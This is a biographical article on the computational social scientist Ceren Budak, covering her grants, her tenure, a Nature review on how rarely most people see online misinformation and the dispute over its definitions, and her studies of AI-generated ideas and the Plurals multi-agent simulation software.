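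Budak continued to work with Singh after the book. The group studied links on Twitter to high- and low-quality information about COVID-19, as well as false claims in the 2020 presidential debates. Singh and Budak also led a $3.4 million NSF project on the future of quantitative research in social science, with $1.2 million going to Michigan.

The CV lists five doctoral advisees. Bozarth (2016–2022) and Rajadesingan (2017–2022) finished the year Budak was promoted, and Mendelsohn (2019–2024) finished two years later. Joshua Ashkinaze started in 2021 and Laura Kurek in 2022.

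### The CAREER award and tenure

In April 2021, Budak won a CAREER award, an NSF grant for faculty early in their careers. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Ceren Budak earns prestigious NSF CAREER award* (2021) gives the amount as $549,999 over five years. The project was to examine how community norms, platform architectures and markets regulate disinformation and hostility between supporters of different parties. These three, along with law, are Lessig's four regulators. Budak had already examined norms in the Reddit studies, architecture in the study of comment sections, and markets in *Market Forces*.

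The university's Board of Regents approved Budak's promotion to associate professor with tenure on May 19, 2022, effective September 1. In *Board of Regents approve 6 UMSI faculty for promotions* (2022), the School of Information described Budak as an interdisciplinary scholar in computational social science, specifically political communication. The only research it singled out was the CAREER project. Because the school was celebrating its own faculty, the description shows what Michigan valued in Budak's work but is not an independent judgment of it.

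## Research centers, recent work and honors since 2022

In September 2022, the month of her promotion, Budak became a faculty associate at the Center for Political Studies, part of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, according to her CV. She kept working on elections, and her profile page at the center lists a 2026 book, *American Presidential Campaigns in the Attention Economy*, written with four of her co-authors on *Words That Matter*.

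By May 2026, Budak was also associate director of a second Michigan center, the Center for Social Media Responsibility, which was founded in 2018. The center creates metrics and tools to help product managers, designers and engineers at social media companies set policy responsibly. It regards them as the people who make policy at those companies day to day. Resnick was its director in December 2020, when Libby Hemphill became associate director, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Center for Social Media Responsibility names Hemphill to leadership role* (2020). Outside Michigan, Budak served on a National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine committee on how social media affects young people's well-being, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's profile *Ceren Budak* (2026).

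### Following the money at Stanford

Budak spent the 2023–24 academic year as one of 36 fellows at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Ceren Budak earns Stanford University Fellowship from the Center for Advanced Study* (2023), she planned to extend her advertising studies to other kinds of ads and more platforms, and to use the results to find ways to cut off disinformation producers' income.

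In "Demystifying the Disinformation Marketplace", an episode of the Stanford center's podcast *Human Centered*, Budak told the journalist John Markoff that she hoped to build tools showing which brands and ad firms support which misinformation producers, so that consumers and journalists could put pressure on the companies. She had already discussed her findings with people at Google. One explanation she heard was that the company did not want to be an arbiter of truth, and that advertisers could already block publishers they disliked. She asked whether advertisers did this and was told that they mostly did not.

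That year, Budak also looked beyond advertising to donations, including whether well-established nonprofits give money to misinformation sites that have nonprofit status themselves. She also returned to what distinguishes low-credibility publishers from traditional ones, a question her comparison of five fake news lists had left open.

### How much misinformation people see

In June 2024, *Nature* published *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a research review by Budak, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, the economist David Rothschild, Emily Thorson of Syracuse University, and Watts, Budak's co-author on the Gezi study. The review disputed three common claims about social media: that people see a lot of false and extremist content there, that algorithms are the main reason they see it, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarization.

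They attributed the first claim partly to large numbers reported without a denominator. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, a figure the press repeated widely. Far fewer people noticed the estimate that these posts made up 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Untrustworthy sites accounted for 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites around that election. In a study that also counted television, fake news sites made up 0.1 percent of Americans' media diet. Americans estimate that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

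Even these averages overstate what a typical person sees, because a few people consume most of the content:

| Content | Group | Group's share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts | 1% of users | 70% |
| Extremist YouTube channels, 2020 | 6.3% of YouTube users | 79.8% |
| Vaccine-skeptical content, 2016–2019 | Less than 1% of Americans | 85% |
| Untrustworthy websites, 2016 campaign | The 20% of Americans with the most conservative information diets | 62% |

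Many studies also count what people share, which is public and easy to collect, instead of what they read. In one US study of Facebook, fake news sites received 7.0 percent of the clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5 percent of clicks in representative data. Budak's own 2019 study used election tweets, so it is also poor evidence of what voters read.

In the most comprehensive study of algorithms that Budak and colleagues knew of, researchers switched a large random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The algorithmic feed had shown people more from politically like-minded sources but less from untrustworthy ones. The switch had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. On YouTube, only 0.4 percent of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and many viewers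 reached those videos through subscriptions or links on other sites. In Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), Rothschild called it "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

The Facebook evidence later became less certain. The experiment was one of several that academics ran with Meta, Facebook's owner, around the 2020 election. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), other scientists criticized Meta for not making clear that it had also adjusted its standard algorithm during that period. If the standard feed was unusually clean then, comparing against it could make algorithms look less harmful than they normally are. Budak and colleagues had separately acknowledged that researchers struggle to distinguish the influence of algorithms from that of people's choices, because algorithms learn from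 those choices and also determine the options.

The third claim rests largely on the fact that social media and polarization grew over the same decades. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people reduced their use of Facebook. In the United States, this had no measurable effect on hostility between supporters of different parties, although people's positions on issues moved closer together. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who used Facebook less came to view other ethnic groups less favorably. In these experiments only a few people cut back while everyone else stayed online, so the results cannot show what a society without social media would be like. Budak and colleagues considered that question probably unanswerable.

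Even so, they did not conclude that platforms should do nothing. They cited worrying evidence that links social media to hate crimes and civil unrest, and argued that the danger is greatest among the few people who consume the most false and extremist content. In the Pulitzer Center article, Nyhan gave the example of "Pizzagate," a conspiracy theory about a Washington pizza parlor. Millions of people came across it and one of them turned up there with a gun, a case that an average effect across all of them would hide.

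Budak and colleagues therefore wanted platforms to measure how much false and extremist content its heaviest consumers see. On the podcast, Budak called average exposure "a really low bar" for companies, because most people see so little of this content. In the review, she and her colleagues also held platforms responsible for tools, including subscriptions and payments, that help producers of such content reach and profit from their audiences. They asked companies to share more data with outside researchers, with privacy protections, and to run experiments with them.

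Most of the research comes from the United States and Western Europe, and the authors expected the problem to be worse elsewhere. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding and handling false or misleading content, but only 13 percent of that time went to countries other than the United States.

### A dispute over definitions

A comment in the same issue of *Nature*, *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, had a very different emphasis. In it, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) responded to critics who regard the alarm over misinformation as a moral panic. They cited a July 2023 survey in which almost 40 percent of Americans, and almost 70 percent of Republicans, denied that the 2020 presidential election was legitimate. They compared calls to wait for more evidence to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. Their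 recommendations included fact-checking and "prebunking," which means warning people about a false claim or misleading technique before they encounter it.

The survey shows that a false belief can be very common, but not that people got it from fake news sites or trolls. Budak and colleagues mentioned the same election claims as an example of politicians and the mainstream press amplifying misinformation, so the survey is compatible with both articles.

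In December, the same seven authors responded more directly to the low-exposure argument in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024). They argued that misinformation does affect important beliefs and behaviors and is common enough to matter "if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied."

Much of the dispute is about that condition. In *Misinformed about misinformation*, Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024) criticized Budak's article by name for defining misinformation narrowly, as false claims from unreliable clickbait sites. They argued that the effects would be much larger if the term also covered hyperpartisan content from mainstream outlets. Budak's article is a review of many studies, some of them about extremist videos or vaccine content, though they described it as a study that measured clickbait. But most of the studies it relies on do classify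 content by its source, and so miss misleading stories from reputable outlets.

In early 2021, the *Chicago Tribune* ran the headline "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine." The story was factual and made clear that the authorities had not established a link to the vaccine, but many of the more than 54 million Americans who saw it on Facebook would have seen only the headline. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, Jennifer Allen and David Rand reported that misleading coverage of rare deaths after vaccination increased vaccine hesitancy nearly 50 times as much as content that fact-checkers had flagged as false. Allen's team estimated that 3 million more Americans might have gotten the vaccine if Facebook users had not seen this coverage. The team did not observe who got vaccinated, so its estimate relies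 on converting people's stated intentions into vaccinations.

Nyhan rejected the broader definition. "I don't think it's useful to call [the Tribune story] misinformation," he said in the Pulitzer Center article. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. In a 2023 survey of 150 experts, more than half leaned toward counting clickbait headlines as misinformation.

Budak's earlier comparison of fake news lists had already shown how much depends on such choices. The *Nature* review makes a strong case that most Americans seldom see outright fake news, but it does not establish the same for misleading news. The two sides agree more on what to do than their papers' titles suggest. Allen and Rand wanted more scrutiny of politicians and the mainstream press, and Budak and colleagues also asked how to discourage both from spreading falsehoods.

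### AI-generated ideas and simulated discussions

Budak also began to study AI with Ashkinaze, her doctoral student, and Eric Gilbert, a colleague at the School of Information. Budak, Gilbert and Sarita Schoenebeck shared a 2021 grant from the Mercury Project to combat health disinformation on social networks.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on what happens when AI-generated ideas circulate among human ones. The 844 volunteers came mostly from a newsletter for creative professionals and a Reddit forum. They ranked a set of example ideas before thinking of their own creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe. In the control condition, all the examples came from people. In the other four conditions, ChatGPT had written either a few or many of them, and the researchers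 either labeled these as AI or did not.

Each answer became an example for the next participants in the same condition, so any influence could build up as ideas passed from person to person. Every chain started over after 20 answers. The researchers ran 175 chains and collected 3,414 answers.

They scored originality with a language model trained on human ratings, whose scores had a correlation of 0.81 with people's judgments. To measure diversity, they converted each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two ideas a and b is

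distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance between two ideas is 0 when their vectors point in the same direction and grows as their meanings diverge. The diversity of a set of ideas is the median distance between all pairs.

AI examples had no detectable effect on the originality of ideas, but large numbers of examples made the ideas more varied. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference from the control condition, many AI examples had an effect on diversity of 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without. A few unlabeled examples had an effect of 0.11, and a few labeled ones had no significant effect.

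In chains where people saw only human examples, their ideas grew more alike, with diversity falling by 0.39 points per step on a scale that multiplies the distances by 100. With many AI examples, the estimated trend was slightly upward, at 0.14 to 0.18 points per step. Because this upward trend is small, the AI probably helped mainly by keeping people's ideas from converging, rather than by making them increasingly varied.

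Several other studies have found that people produce more similar work when they use AI to generate ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggested that seeing AI ideas among human ones may affect people differently than working with a chatbot themselves. Their evidence comes from a single short task and an early model, ChatGPT-3.5, and later models may have different effects.

The second project used AI to imitate the discussion itself. A language model normally gives one answer, even to a question on which people disagree. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) presented open-source software in which several models answer as different people and can respond to one another. The paper appeared in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

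A user of Plurals first creates "agents," language models with instructions about whom to play. To create a conservative agent, for example, the software picks a conservative respondent from the American National Election Studies survey and writes that person's demographics and political views into the instructions. The user then decides which agents see which answers. Agents can work separately, build on one another's answers in a chain, debate in pairs, or form a network in which some agents' answers reach more of the others. Additional instructions, some based on theories of democratic deliberation, tell agents how to treat what they read, such as whether to favor rational arguments or value personal stories. Another language model, the moderator, can summarize the answers at the end.

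The researchers tested Plurals as a substitute for a focus group. In each of three experiments, 20 people from the target audience repeatedly chose between two texts without knowing which one the simulated group had helped write:

| Audience | Text | Alternative | Chose the simulated group's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Solar panel product | One model, simple request | 88% |
| Liberal parents | Charter school description | One model, reasoning step by step | 69% |
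| Liberals | Homeless shelter proposal | One model, reasoning step by step | 66% |

In pilots of the solar experiment, a single model that had to appeal to conservatives often used political stereotypes, such as a company founded by a veteran. Simulated conservatives mostly asked for practical features instead. This difference is a plausible reason for the large margin.

The other two results are harder to interpret. One model drafted an idea, three simulated liberals criticized it, and another model revised it. The competing text was not revised, so some of the advantage may have come from redrafting rather than from the simulated people. Ashkinaze and colleagues noted that beating a simple alternative does not prove the system is useful in general, and that researchers still do not know when such personas work. They thought real focus groups would be better if money and recruitment were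 no obstacle.

They also recognized that software for finding what appeals to an audience can help persuade that audience of anything. As a possible safeguard, they gave moderators a value to protect, either the environment or people's physical safety, and told them to refuse only requests that violated it. The moderators decided correctly in 91 percent of 360 trials, but each request clearly violated just one of the two values, and real requests are often less clear.

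### Giving users a say in their feeds

On May 5, 2026, the Carnegie Corporation of New York named Budak one of 24 Andrew Carnegie Fellows, according to the Center for Political Studies' *Ceren Budak* (2026). Each fellow receives $200,000 for research on political polarization and can use the money to take a sabbatical of up to two years. Budak's project is called "User Agency and the Trade-offs of Reducing Polarization Online."

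The project builds on Budak's research into changes to social media algorithms. Carnegie Corporation of New York credits her with leading and contributing to large field experiments across several institutions that test such changes on people in everyday settings. This research showed that the same change can work better for some people and platforms than for others, and can improve one desirable outcome while worsening another. Budak plans to build educational tools that let people explore how a change might affect their own feeds, experiences and attitudes. She will then test whether outcomes improve when users and communities have a real say in the algorithms.

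In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Ceren Budak earns 2026 Andrew Carnegie Fellowship* (2026), Budak said that researchers or platforms had designed most earlier interventions without asking users. But giving users more control over their feeds could let the heaviest consumers of extremist content get more of it if, as the *Nature* review suggests, they mostly seek it out.
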